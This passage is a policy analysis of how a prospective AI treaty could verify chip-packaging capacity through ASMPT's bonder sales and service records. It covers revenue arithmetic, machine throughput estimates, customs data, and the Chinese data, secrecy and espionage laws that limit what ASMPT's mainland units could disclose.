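The range for bonders alone is slightly narrower. ASMPT counts several other products as advanced packaging, including machines that assemble optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. Transceiver machines brought in about US$75 million, which leaves at most US$264 million for thermo-compression bonders. At an assumed US$1 million to US$2 million each, that is no more than about 130 to 260 machines in six months. The accounts are consistent with China having bought any number of these, from none to all.

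ASMPT states in its annual report that its mainstream business in China, meaning everything except advanced packaging, grew by around 18% in 2025. Its total revenue from China grew by only 12%, so some of the HK$5,065 million it earned there in 2024 must have come from advanced packaging. If all of it had been mainstream, 18% growth would have brought mainstream revenue to about HK$5,977 million in 2025, which is about HK$306 million more than ASMPT earned in China from all its products. The smallest amount of 2024 advanced packaging revenue that fits these figures is about HK$260 million, though this minimum could be HK$20 million higher or lower because "around 18%" is rounded.

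ASMPT sold advanced-packaging equipment in China in 2024, but the HK$260 million might not include any thermo-compression bonders. The category also covers precise machines that flip chips and place them face down, and circuit-board machines that build small modules.

The same figures show that more than two-thirds of the growth in advanced-packaging sales in 2025 must have come from outside China. Worldwide, these sales rose by roughly HK$960 million. If every advanced-packaging sale in 2024 had been to China, Chinese mainstream revenue would have been about HK$1,880 million that year and, after growing by 18%, HK$2,210 million in 2025. Subtracting this from the Chinese total leaves about HK$3,460 million for advanced packaging in 2025, an increase of about HK$270 million. If China's share of the 2024 sales was smaller, its advanced-packaging sales rose by less than this or fell.

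This fits ASMPT's own account of the year, in which the share of revenue from Asia outside China rose from 24% to 34%, largely because of thermo-compression bonders. Sales of these bonders rose by about 146% and were also the main reason its advanced-packaging revenue grew.

The only evidence for 2026 is the country table. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, revenue from Taiwan doubled to HK$1,095.5 million and revenue from Malaysia nearly tripled to HK$867.9 million. Revenue from South Korea, home of the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory, fell from HK$877.3 million to HK$313.9 million. These changes prove little, because ASMPT also sells wire bonders in all of these places, but they are what one would expect if contractors were buying bonders and memory makers were waiting.

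### Whether ASMPT has sold bonders to Chinese buyers

No public evidence seems to show ASMPT selling a thermo-compression bonder to a Chinese memory maker or packaging contractor. ASMPT's order announcements give the number of machines and what they will package, which is more than its accounts provide, but they do not always name the buyer. ASMPT described the buyer of fifteen chip-to-substrate machines only as a major contractor working with a leading foundry. In June 2026 ASMPT (2026) announced a repeat order for eight chip-to-wafer machines from a "leading global integrated device manufacturer", a firm that both designs and makes chips. On its product pages, ASMPT says more than 500 of its thermo-compression systems are in mass production worldwide, but it does not break that figure down by country.

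The latest results have the same gap. In its third-quarter announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月之二零二六年第三季度未经审核业绩公布* (2026), ASMPT reports record orders for chip-to-substrate bonders. It attributes them mainly to contractors serving the leading advanced-logic customer, and partly to other AI-related packaging work that it does not identify. A Chinese buyer could have placed some of those other orders. Management's discussion of the quarter gives no revenue figure for China, so outsiders get the national total only twice a year.

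Trade journalists sometimes name companies that ASMPT does not. ASMPT told shareholders that it had begun an exclusive joint evaluation with "a key memory player". That company is probably Samsung, because ZDNet Korea's *삼성전자, ASMPT와 HBM TC본더 평가...공급망 다변화 지속* (2026) had reported in April that Samsung planned a joint evaluation of ASMPT's bonder for high-bandwidth memory. In such an evaluation, the toolmaker installs its machine on the customer's production line to test it, so journalists had probably identified the site of an ASMPT bonder even though Samsung might never buy it.

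The lack of similar reports about China is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that ASMPT has not sold many bonders there. Korean reporters cover Samsung's suppliers very closely, while a Chinese chipmaker that fears foreign export controls has good reason to keep its suppliers' names secret.

China has companies that need such machines. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* relays a report by The Information that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun early, limited production of HBM3E, the second-newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. CXMT could start mass production in 2027, and the Chinese chip designers Cambricon and T-Head are already testing the memory with their processors. A stack of HBM3E has eight or twelve memory chips, so CXMT must be using machines to bond them, but Tom's Hardware does not identify the supplier.

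At least one foreign maker, Hanmi Semiconductor, expects to sell bonders for AI packaging in China. At a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026, it showed new machines for mounting processors and memory on an interposer. ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026) reports that Chinese and Taiwanese foundries had asked for the machines and that Hanmi was about to supply them. So there is Chinese demand for foreign bonders, and ASMPT could be meeting some of it without its accounts showing it.

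### How much a few missing machines matter

How accurate a report must be depends on how many AI chips one machine can help make in a year.

accelerators per machine-year = good bonds per year ÷ bonds per accelerator

An accelerator is an AI processor packaged with its memory. A machine's good bonds per year are its bonds per hour, multiplied by the hours it runs in a year and by the share of those bonds that end up in a working product.

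ASMPT's financial reports do not give an hourly output for its bonders, so every input in the table is an assumption. The memory rows count only the bonds inside the memory stacks. All but one of these rows assume 96 bonds per accelerator (eight stacks of twelve chips), and the other assumes 32 (four stacks of eight). The chip-to-substrate rows count the one bond that attaches the assembled piece to its base. This bond is likely to be slower because the piece is much larger.

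| Work and case | Bonds per hour | Hours per year | Share that ends up good | Bonds per accelerator | Accelerators per machine-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, slow | 120 | 5,000 | 70% | 96 | about 4,400 |
| Memory, middle | 400 | 6,000 | 90% | 96 | 22,500 |
| Memory, fast | 900 | 7,500 | 95% | 96 | about 66,800 |
| Memory, middle, simpler accelerator | 400 | 6,000 | 90% | 32 | 67,500 |
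| Chip-to-substrate, slow | 10 | 5,000 | 80% | 1 | 40,000 |
| Chip-to-substrate, middle | 20 | 6,000 | 90% | 1 | 108,000 |
| Chip-to-substrate, fast | 60 | 7,500 | 95% | 1 | 427,500 |

The estimates for memory differ by a factor of about fifteen, mostly because of the assumed speed. At the fast chip-to-substrate rate, the more than 50 bonders that contractors ordered in July 2026 could package over 21 million accelerators a year, more than the world's stock of frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. The contractors would probably not have ordered so many if each machine could do that much, so the middle or slow rate is more plausible.

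Suppose a treaty office wants to notice any hidden plant that could make 100,000 accelerators a year. The plant would need 23 bonders for its memory stacks in the slow case, five in the middle case and two in the fast case. For the chip-to-substrate step, it would need three machines at the slow rate and one at the middle or fast rate.

Five bonders would be at most 1% of the systems that ASMPT has in mass production. They would cost US$5 million to US$10 million, or about 1 to 2% of ASMPT's half-year revenue from China. Nobody could tell from the published accounts that five bonders were missing, and even a confidential report that was 99% complete might omit an entire plant with that many. A treaty office would therefore have to account for each machine separately.

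These numbers assume a bonder has enough parts. In the middle case, one machine joins more than two million good memory chips a year. To supply that many to a hidden plant, CXMT or any other memory maker would have to give up a good deal of ordinary production. The plant would also need processors from a fab. A few missing bonders would therefore be a reason to check memory and processor output, but would not by themselves show that anyone has made 100,000 accelerators.

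A plant's operator could also cheat by running declared machines longer than it reports. Running fifty bonders 10% longer than reported would add as much output as five undeclared machines. Even a perfect list of sales and addresses would not reveal this, but service records that include running hours might, which is another reason they would be useful to a treaty.

### Checking ASMPT's figures against other records

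Customs agencies record machines that cross a border, and their records don't depend on ASMPT's published accounts. In the international classification of goods, heading 8486 covers chipmaking machines, and subheading 8486.40 includes those that assemble chips. Singapore publishes its exports and China publishes its imports, so a treaty office could compare two counts of roughly the same machines, and Beijing controls only the Chinese count.

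The comparison would test the total but provide little information about ASMPT's bonders. Kulicke & Soffa, which makes both wire bonders and thermo-compression bonders, also manufactures in Singapore, so the national figure mixes the two companies' machines. It also mixes cheap and expensive machines, though analysts can try to separate these by price because customs agencies usually record the number of machines and their value.

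For example, suppose China imports 200 assembly machines worth US$30 million in one month. (All the figures here are invented.) If an ordinary wire or die bonder costs US$100,000 and a thermo-compression bonder costs US$1.5 million, about seven of the 200 are thermo-compression bonders. But if ordinary machines cost US$150,000 on average, none are. Seven machines could be enough for a hidden plant, so this method is too crude to find one. It would work better where a country's own, more detailed codes list wire bonders separately, or where shipments are so few that one expensive machine stands out.

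Hong Kong complicates the count because it is a separate customs territory through which much of the mainland's trade passes. Suppose ASMPT ships ten bonders from Singapore to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sends six of them on to Shenzhen. Singapore records ten exports to Hong Kong and none to the mainland. Hong Kong records ten imports and six re-exports. China records six imports of Singaporean origin. Comparing only Singapore's records with China's would show six imports with no matching exports to the mainland, while adding all the figures together would count the same six machines several times. The records can be reconciled only by tracing each machine from one record to the next. Even then, the four bonders left in Hong Kong may be in a warehouse, in use, or waiting for another buyer.

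Government officials can see the customs declaration for each shipment, which normally names the sender and the receiver. These declarations are much better evidence than the published totals, and Singapore could check them without asking China. But they still depend on what the exporter wrote, and they identify only the first receiver. If a dealer then moves a bonder from Shenzhen to an undeclared plant in Chengdu, customs records will not show the move because the machine does not cross a border.

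The buyers' own filings could help inspectors check declared plants, though the owner of a secret plant would be very unlikely to disclose its machines. JCET, one of China's largest packaging contractors, is listed in Shanghai and publishes what it spends on equipment. A company preparing to list its shares may also describe its main machines in its prospectus. Inspectors could compare these disclosures with ASMPT's sales to the same company. But annual accounts usually combine all machinery in one number, and Chinese companies often identify their suppliers only by letters.

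ASMPT could remove much of the uncertainty by reporting how many thermo-compression bonders it shipped to each country. The company must already have this information to bill its customers, and auditors could check it against the invoices that support the revenue figures. ASMPT might refuse to publish the numbers, since Hanmi would learn exactly where ASMPT is gaining customers, but a treaty office could accept them in confidence. They would not show where in China a bonder went. They would show how many went to China, which for now could be anywhere from none to all of them, and other governments could compare that figure with customs records.

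### Machines that ASMPT could never report

Hanmi has 71.2% of the market for bonders used to make high-bandwidth memory, according to a TechInsights estimate cited in 아시아경제's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 '2.5D TC 본더' 첫 공개* (2026). If China buys bonders from foreign makers in similar proportions, which outsiders cannot confirm, the records of a Chinese memory plant's machines are more likely to be in South Korea than in Singapore. A treaty could get records from both countries if both governments joined.

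Outsiders would find it harder to learn about machines that a chipmaker builds for itself. Samsung has bought most of its bonders for high-bandwidth memory from its subsidiary Semes, according to ZDNet Korea. A Chinese chipmaker could do the same, and no foreign supplier would have a record of the machines.

*Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's largest toolmakers are also buying their way into advanced packaging through hybrid bonding, the newer alternative to thermo-compression. American export controls limit China's access to the tools for making smaller transistors, and analysts told Hsiao that stacking chips and connecting them more densely is one of the few ways left for Chinese firms to narrow the performance gap. The controls therefore give Chinese firms a strong commercial reason to replace the machines that ASMPT could report, even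 if no one wants to hide a plant.

The harm to verification would probably be large relative to the Chinese toolmakers' market share. If they supplied a fifth of the bonders in China, ASMPT and the other foreign makers could still report the remaining four-fifths. But someone planning a secret plant would equip it with the unreported machines and leave the foreign ones in declared factories. The foreign makers' lists could then be complete and match China's declarations without revealing the plant.

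How soon this happens depends partly on when hybrid bonding replaces thermo-compression in memory. ZDNet Korea reported in April 2026 that no maker of high-bandwidth memory had used hybrid bonding commercially. The industry's standards body is considering raising the limit on stack thickness from about 775 micrometres to about 900. Thicker stacks are easier to build with existing bonders, and ZDNet Korea suggests that the change could delay widespread hybrid bonding by five years. Hanmi is aiming for mass production with its own hybrid machine in 2029 or 2030.

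Chinese firms may switch sooner because they have more to gain from stacking and less access to the alternatives. Their first hybrid bonders may be slow or spoil many chips, and a hidden plant would then need more bonders, staff and parts. The foreign bonders already in China will stay in use for years and need repairs, so ASMPT's records of past sales could remain useful for some time after its new sales stop being a good guide to what China can build.

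## What Chinese law allows ASMPT's mainland units to disclose

Chinese law lets companies send ordinary business records abroad, so ASMPT's mainland units can probably share most of their sales and service records with Singapore. The law is much stricter when a foreign authority requests the information, when Chinese officials have classed it as important or secret, or when someone gathers it on behalf of a foreign body. A report for an AI treaty could involve all three. No Chinese court or regulator seems to have ruled on a request of this kind, so the best guides are the wording of the laws and how officials have treated foreign investigators.

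### The main rules

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) and *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) deal directly with information leaving China. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) and the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) protect secrets. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations (known as Decree 834) on supply-chain security. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun translates them in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. The criminal penalties in the table come from China's Criminal Law.

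| Rule | Who must obey it | What it restricts | Who can permit an exception | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Organisations and people on the mainland | Giving data stored on the mainland to a foreign court or law-enforcement body | "The competent authorities", which the article does not name | Up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million and possible loss of licence if the consequences are serious; up to 500,000 yuan for managers |
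| Data Security Law, Article 31 | Anyone who collects or produces important data while operating on the mainland | Sending important data abroad outside the official transfer rules | The national cyberspace authority, through a security assessment | Up to 1 million yuan, or 10 million and possible loss of licence in serious cases; up to 1 million yuan for managers |
| Export Control Law, Article 32 | Organisations and people in China | Giving foreign parties export-control information that may endanger national security or interests | The article has no exception | No fine of its own; other laws apply |
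| State Secrets Law | Every organisation and citizen | Sending state secrets abroad without approval | The responsible government departments | Usually five to ten years in prison for illegally giving secrets or intelligence to a foreign body; up to life in especially serious cases, and possibly death where the harm is particularly grave |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Anyone, including foreign organisations | Stealing secrets, intelligence or other data related to national security or interests, or illegally providing them | The article has no exception | The same penalties for crimes; fines and up to 15 days' detention for lesser cases |
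| Decree 834, Article 13 | Any organisation or person | Gathering supply-chain information in China in breach of other rules | The article names no office | Whatever the other rules provide |

The fines alone would not deter ASMPT. The largest in the table, 10 million yuan (about HK$11 million), is roughly 0.3% of what the group earned in China in the first half of 2026. Losing a business licence or having an engineer arrested would be far worse. Under Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law, officials can also stop anyone they suspect of espionage from leaving China.

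### Whether a treaty secretariat is a foreign law-enforcement body

Article 36 of the Data Security Law covers every record on the mainland. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a Stanford University translation, defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. If a treaty's secretariat (its permanent office) counts as a foreign law-enforcement body, ASMPT's mainland units would need official approval to send it even one serial number.

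The Chinese text forbids giving data to law-enforcement bodies of a "foreign country" (外国), and DigiChina translates the phrase as institutions "of foreign countries". This wording may not cover a treaty secretariat, which would belong to all the treaty's members rather than to one country. The official English translation uses "overseas" instead, which could include an international office in Geneva.

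Chinese lawmakers also tend to name international organisations when they want a rule to cover them. Article 32 of the Export Control Law and Article 14 of Decree 834 both list international organisations separately from countries and regions, but Article 36 of the Data Security Law, passed eight months after the Export Control Law, does not mention them.

"Law enforcement" would also be an odd description of a secretariat's work if its staff only compared reports and asked questions, and could not fine or prosecute anyone. On the wording alone, Article 36 probably does not cover such a secretariat.

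Chinese officials might read Article 36 more broadly. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), a law firm's early reading, raised the possibility that the article covers private foreign parties collecting evidence for civil disputes. If so, whether it applies would depend on what the recipient plans to do with the data, and officials could easily apply it to a secretariat looking for treaty violations.

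The closest precedent involves the European Union, which is not a country either. In April 2026 the State Council issued Decree 835, which lets the Justice Ministry declare that a foreign measure overreaches, after which nobody may help carry it out. The decree's text, in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), refers to measures by a "foreign state", but the ministry's only two declarations so far have both been against the EU, according to *State Council Decree 835*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. They concerned EU investigations into foreign subsidies to Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and to the online retailer JD.com.

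CMS reads the August 2026 JD.com decision as allowing the investigation to continue but restricting investigators' demands for information about operations inside China. The ministry did not specify which information. CMS warns that the restriction may also affect suppliers and customers whom investigators ask for help. ASMPT would be in that position if a treaty office asked it about a Chinese factory.

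The comparison is imperfect, because the European Commission can fine companies and a secretariat probably could not. But the two decisions make it risky to assume that Chinese officials would exempt a secretariat just because it serves many countries.

How the report reached the secretariat would also matter. Suppose Singapore required ASMPT to file its reports with a national authority, the government office that handles a state's treaty declarations. If that office could inspect and fine companies, it would fit Article 36's description well, and ASMPT's mainland units would need approval before sending it anything stored on the mainland. ASMPT could avoid this problem by reporting directly to the secretariat, but only if the secretariat did not pass the raw records to governments. If prosecutors in Washington or Singapore could read them, Chinese officials would have good grounds for calling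 the secretariat an intermediary. The treaty could instead let the secretariat share its findings with governments but not the company's files.

If Article 36 does not apply, mainland units would not need approval for every record, but the other restrictions would remain. The important-data rules cover transfers to anyone abroad, Article 32 of the Export Control Law covers information given to any party overseas, and the Counter-Espionage Law covers all foreign institutions. A treaty secretariat would fall into all three categories, whether or not it enforced any law.

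### Who decides what is important

Article 21 of the Data Security Law leaves it to national departments, regions and industry regulators to draw up catalogues of important data, based on how much harm a leak could do. A higher category, core data, covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. Breaking the rules for core data carries a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan if it endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests.

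Later regulations eased the requirements on companies. In 2024 the cyberspace authority waived its security assessment for data generated in international trade and cross-border manufacturing, provided the data include no personal information or important data. The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, require companies to identify important data under official rules. But a company does not have to submit data for assessment as important data unless a department or region has told it, or announced publicly, that the data are important.

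If regulators have not classed bonder repairs as important data, ASMPT's Shenzhen office can send repair reports to Singapore without an assessment. The company could ask a regulator to confirm this, but asking might prompt the regulator to add bonder repairs to the catalogue.

The regulators' view could also change. Article 7 of Decree 834 calls for a list of critical sectors, which the government had not published when CMS wrote *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security*. In *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts* (2026), Faegre Drinker expects the list to bring new restrictions on collecting data in those sectors and sending it abroad. Chipmaking would be an obvious candidate for the list. Even if the reports a treaty relied on could leave China freely at first, they might need an assessment a year later.

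The amount of data also matters, because the 2025 regulations define important data partly by its scale and precision. An outsider would learn very little from a report that an engineer replaced a heater in Suzhou, but a table of every ASMPT bonder in China, with addresses and running hours, would help them estimate how many memory stacks the country can make. A treaty office would want the table because it is complete, but its completeness could also lead officials to restrict it.

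### Secrets and espionage

China's State Secrets Law limits what officials can classify, at least on paper. It defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a set time. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), which reproduces the Chinese text, sets out the procedure. Central and provincial bodies can classify secrets at all three levels, city-level bodies can use the lower two, and any of them can authorise other organisations to classify. The organisation responsible must mark secret documents and may not mark anything else as secret.

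An engineer repairing a bonder at an ordinary packaging plant should therefore rarely come across a state secret without warning. At a plant that does defence work, the customer should have imposed precautions before the engineer arrived. Article 42 requires organisations to sign a confidentiality agreement with firms they hire for work involving secrets. Under Article 37, special rules apply even to sharing secrets with organisations that foreigners have set up in China, which would include ASMPT's mainland units.

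These safeguards have two weak points. First, when officials investigate a suspected leak, Article 53 lets national or provincial secrecy departments decide whether the information was secret and at what level. An engineer who sent an unmarked report might therefore learn its status only after the investigation had begun. Second, Article 36 of the same law deals with data that become secret when combined, so repair reports that are harmless individually could become secret once ASMPT put them in one file.

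The Counter-Espionage Law reaches further, since Article 4 covers secrets, intelligence and any other "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". Nobody has to classify or mark such information beforehand, and the article does not define national interests. The main limit is that providing the information has to be illegal. If ASMPT has followed the data-transfer rules and the customer has agreed to the transfer, the company can reasonably argue that it provided nothing illegally. An engineer who secretly emailed the secretariat about a hidden plant would have almost no basis for that argument, so a treaty that asked mainland staff to act as whistleblowers would put them in serious danger.

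Article 32 of the Export Control Law is also unclear, because it does not define "export control-related information". Read narrowly, the term means information about China's own controls and the exporters subject to them. A broad reading adds information that helps a foreign government apply its controls, which could include a service report showing that a bonder is still at the factory named in an export licence. If a treaty office shared such reports with officials who license chip equipment, the broad reading would be much easier to defend.

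### How far to believe the warnings

Lawyers disagree about how much these laws threaten ordinary business. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, notes that the revision kept the old, broad definition of state secrets and argues that its ambiguity gives officials wide discretion. *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that such fears are exaggerated and that a much-discussed new category, "work secrets", is aimed mainly at government staff.

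Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes most of the 2024 changes as updates that would not greatly affect businesses, but it points out that the law does not clearly define work secrets and advises companies doing due diligence to adjust their procedures. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* similarly finds that the changes mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to secrets, but it says multinationals that deal with these agencies and companies need to take care.

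Geopolitechs is probably closer to the truth for a typical foreign company. But the most important reports for an AI treaty would be about hidden plants and plants that make processors for military or government use, where officials are most likely to claim secrecy. The laws could therefore block those few reports even if they did little harm to ASMPT's normal business in China.

The same disagreement has arisen over Article 13 of Decree 834. Zhong Lun's summary calls it an explicit ban on unauthorised supply-chain investigations. The firm's translation supports a weaker reading, in which officials may act against people who gather supply-chain information in breach of some other rule. CMS concludes that the article creates no new prohibition, but can't rule out that officials will apply it to routine factory audits and questionnaires.

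CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for security export controls, also reads Article 13 as a hint that China may restrict such information-gathering. In *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the regulations to discourage extensive data collection that could expose sensitive industrial information. ASMPT would also struggle to find anyone who could confirm in advance that a report was acceptable, because many ministries and the provinces share responsibility for supply-chain security, according to Akin's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security*.

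Chinese authorities' actions against several foreign research firms in 2023 make the warnings more credible. In March, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. Beijing's statistics bureau later fined Mintz about US$1.5 million for carrying out foreign-related surveys without approval. Mintz announced in March 2025 that all five employees were free. In the spring of 2023, police questioned staff of the consultancy Bain in Shanghai, and state security officers raided Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts. That year China also took countermeasures against an American data-intelligence firm for allegedly gathering sensitive information about Xinjiang and supporting American sanctions. Zhong Lun treats that case as a forerunner of Article 13.

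The statistics bureau fined Mintz under a rule about surveys that is not among the laws in the table, so a company that checked only the well-known security laws could still have broken it. The fine was minor compared with the detention of five people, some or all of them for about two years. ASMPT's mainland managers would probably remember the detentions better than the legal details.

These firms investigated other businesses for foreign clients, whereas ASMPT's engineers record repairs that a Chinese customer has asked for. No public case seems to involve an equipment maker's ordinary service reports.

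But a badly designed treaty could remove this difference. Engineers who send only the reports they already write are keeping the company's own records, but they would be investigating a customer for a foreign body if the treaty required them to note which chips go into the machine or count the other bonders in the room. Although these details would be useful, it would be safer for ASMPT's staff if the treaty required only existing records and left the rest to inspectors.

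### An invoice from Singapore

If ASMPT's Singapore subsidiary sells a bonder to a packaging contractor in Suzhou, and issues and keeps the invoice in Singapore, it could give the invoice to a treaty secretariat or to Singapore's government without Chinese permission. Article 36 of the Data Security Law does not apply, because neither the record nor the company supplying it is on the mainland. The important-data rules cover data that a business collects or produces while operating on the mainland. Article 32 of the Export Control Law binds organisations and people in China, and Article 13 of Decree 834 concerns information-gathering there.

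Article 2 of the Data Security Law lets China pursue people even outside the mainland if their handling of data harms its national security. Chinese officials could not easily punish a company in Singapore for filing an invoice, but they could retaliate against its business in China.

If a mainland subsidiary buys the bonder from Singapore and resells it, the Singapore invoice will name the subsidiary rather than the factory. The treaty office would learn that a bonder had gone to China but not who was using it. A treaty should therefore require ASMPT to record the final customer and delivery address while the machine is still in Singapore, so that the record exists outside China before any Chinese rule on storage could apply.

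### A service report from Shenzhen

A service report is harder to release because ASMPT's staff write and store it on the mainland. Before the company could send one abroad, its lawyers would have to ask roughly these questions.

1. Does the report contain a state secret? The lawyers would check whether the customer does secret work, has marked any documents or has asked the engineer to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the answer is yes, the report should stay in China unless the responsible department approves its release.
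2. Has any regulator classed this kind of information as important data? If so, ASMPT needs a security assessment.
3. Does the report name people? China's personal-information law has its own conditions for sending names abroad, which ASMPT could avoid by deleting the engineer's name and the customer's signature.
4. Who will receive it? A foreign government body that enforces the law can have it only with approval under Article 36. A secretariat probably falls outside Article 36, and ASMPT's own Singapore office almost certainly does.
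5. Why is ASMPT sending it? A report that helps designers in Singapore fix a fault is safer than one that an engineer wrote for a foreign body.

Most reports from commercial plants would probably pass and could then go to Singapore, where designers need information about faults to improve the machines. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, supports treating this as a separate kind of transfer. The guide describes Article 36 as a blocking statute but applies the ordinary rules on data transfers to a company's internal investigations.

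Once a copy is in Singapore, ASMPT's subsidiary there could give it to a treaty office, because the subsidiary is not a mainland organisation. Article 36 does not mention two-step transfers like this. Whether Chinese officials tolerated one would probably depend on when and why ASMPT made the copy. If the company had been sending reports to Singapore every night for years, it would have a convincing engineering reason. ASMPT would therefore be in a stronger position if it set up routine copying well before any treaty came into force, since copying that began the week after a treaty office asked for reports would look like evasion of the law.

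Sending engineers from Singapore would not avoid the problem entirely, because they would be subject to Chinese law while in Suzhou. If they wrote the report after leaving, the file would stay off mainland servers, but they would still have collected the information in China, so the rules on important data and espionage would still matter.

Sidley's *White Collar Defense and Investigations Update* (June 2026) lists flows of industrial and supply-chain information out of China among the things companies should review. ASMPT could use such a review to divide its service form into two parts. The shorter part, with only the serial number, date and site, could go abroad automatically. The longer part, with running hours and details of the customer's process, would wait until a lawyer had reviewed it. This would lose some evidence about undeclared production but keep the information most useful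 for finding a machine.

### A log on the customer's server

Bonders keep a log that typically includes temperatures, pressures, faults and the number of bonds. If the log is on a Chinese customer's server, ASMPT may have no right to it. The service contract might let an engineer read the log to repair the machine, but that does not permit ASMPT to send it to a treaty office. Article 32 of the Data Security Law forbids acquiring data by theft or other illegal means. An engineer who copied the log without permission on behalf of a foreign body would also risk an espionage charge.

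The customer could agree to release the log, and an honest owner of a declared plant might do so. The customer would then have to follow the transfer rules itself, as the company sending the data abroad. But it would have good commercial reasons to refuse, because the log could reveal settings it developed to improve its yield, which a rival could use. The owner of a hidden plant would refuse, or alter the log before releasing it.

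Export controls on technical data could be another obstacle. Article 2 of the Export Control Law includes technical data related to controlled items among the items it controls. If China controls a particular packaging process, the settings in the log might need an export licence. Sending them through ASMPT's Hong Kong office would not help, because the regulations on dual-use goods also apply to transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

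A treaty would do better not to depend on complete logs from China. An inspector mainly needs a count of the bonds the machine has made. With the customer's written agreement, an engineer could copy this number into the service report at each visit. A regulator might still object because the count reveals output, but it would not reveal how the customer makes its chips.

### What Chinese authorities can demand from ASMPT

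The Chinese authorities could also obtain information about treaty monitoring from ASMPT's mainland units. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security officers need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The officers must first complete "strict approval formalities". A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and its responsible managers face up to 100,000 yuan each.

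Under the Counter-Espionage Law, state security officers can also inspect a company's electronic equipment and copy its data, with approval from the head of a city-level office or above. At least two officers must be present and show identification. Article 11 lets them use the information only for counter-espionage and requires them to protect trade secrets. Faegre Drinker warns that Chinese investigations of companies often begin with an unannounced visit, and that officials may demand access to IT systems.

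Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support and assist national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. The article states a general duty and does not describe a procedure for seizing a company's files, so it does not prove that any Chinese employee is a potential spy, as some readers claim. Other laws give officers more specific powers to obtain a database, with approvals and limits attached.

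Still, those limits give a foreign customer little reason to feel reassured. Article 8 of the Counter-Espionage Law also requires people to keep secret what they learn about counter-espionage work. A manager in Shenzhen who had given officers a copy of the service database might be unable to tell the head office in Singapore. ASMPT could then mistakenly, but in good faith, assure its customers that nobody had seen their data.

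These articles allow officers to take information and to punish people who send it abroad illegally, but none of them lets officers order ASMPT to put false entries in a report. An employee who feared arrest might still agree to delete an address without asking which law allowed the request.

The risk to customers outside China depends on which records mainland staff can open. ASMPT's records from Taiwan and South Korea may be on servers in Singapore, but that offers little protection if an engineer in Shenzhen can read them. Article 35 is not expressly limited to data stored on the mainland, and officers could ask the engineer to log in.

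A leading chipmaker would have reason to protect such records, which show its output. Frequent repair calls can reveal that a new process is going badly, and a delivery address can reveal an expansion before the company announces it. ASMPT probably receives much of this information already, but a monitoring duty would require it to collect the information from every customer in a standard form and keep it for years. That would make its records more attractive to Chinese intelligence officers and to the customers' competitors. A customer might respond by doing its own repairs or buying from Hanmi.

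ASMPT could reduce the risk by keeping treaty records in a separate system that no mainland account can open. Mainland staff would send reports to it but could not read anything back, and only a few people in Singapore would hold the keys. Customers in Taiwan and South Korea could hire their own auditors to test these restrictions. Chinese officials would notice that information flowed only out of the country and might use that as a reason to restrict it. ASMPT could partly answer this objection by showing them exactly what the mainland units send, since they can already obtain those records.

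## What the Hong Kong listing and Hong Kong law change

ASMPT's shares trade in Hong Kong, 700 of its employees work there and its auditor has its office there. A company's listing, place of incorporation, staffed offices and records each give a government power over something different, and ASMPT's are not all in Hong Kong.

| Tie | Where ASMPT has it | What a government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
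| Listing | Hong Kong | Require public accounts and announcements, and demand documents when it suspects misconduct |
| Incorporation | Cayman Islands | Decide disputes over directors' duties and shareholders' rights, and place duties on the parent |
| Office with staff | Singapore, Hong Kong, the mainland and elsewhere | Search the office, and question or arrest employees |
| Stored records | Unclear, because ASMPT does not say in its accounts where its servers are | Copy or seize the records, and restrict their transfer abroad |

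If private-equity firms had bought ASMPT in 2024 and delisted it, investors would have lost its published accounts, but the 700 employees would still have worked under Hong Kong law. If ASMPT instead closed its Hong Kong offices and kept the listing, Hong Kong police would have almost nobody to question, but the securities regulator could still demand documents. Neither change would affect which law governs a service report stored on a server in Shenzhen.

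The Cayman Islands are a British territory. If Britain joined an AI treaty, it could extend the treaty to the islands and oblige the parent company to collect reports from the whole group. But a Cayman court could not protect an employee in Shenzhen who broke mainland law by following the parent's instructions.

### What the listing adds

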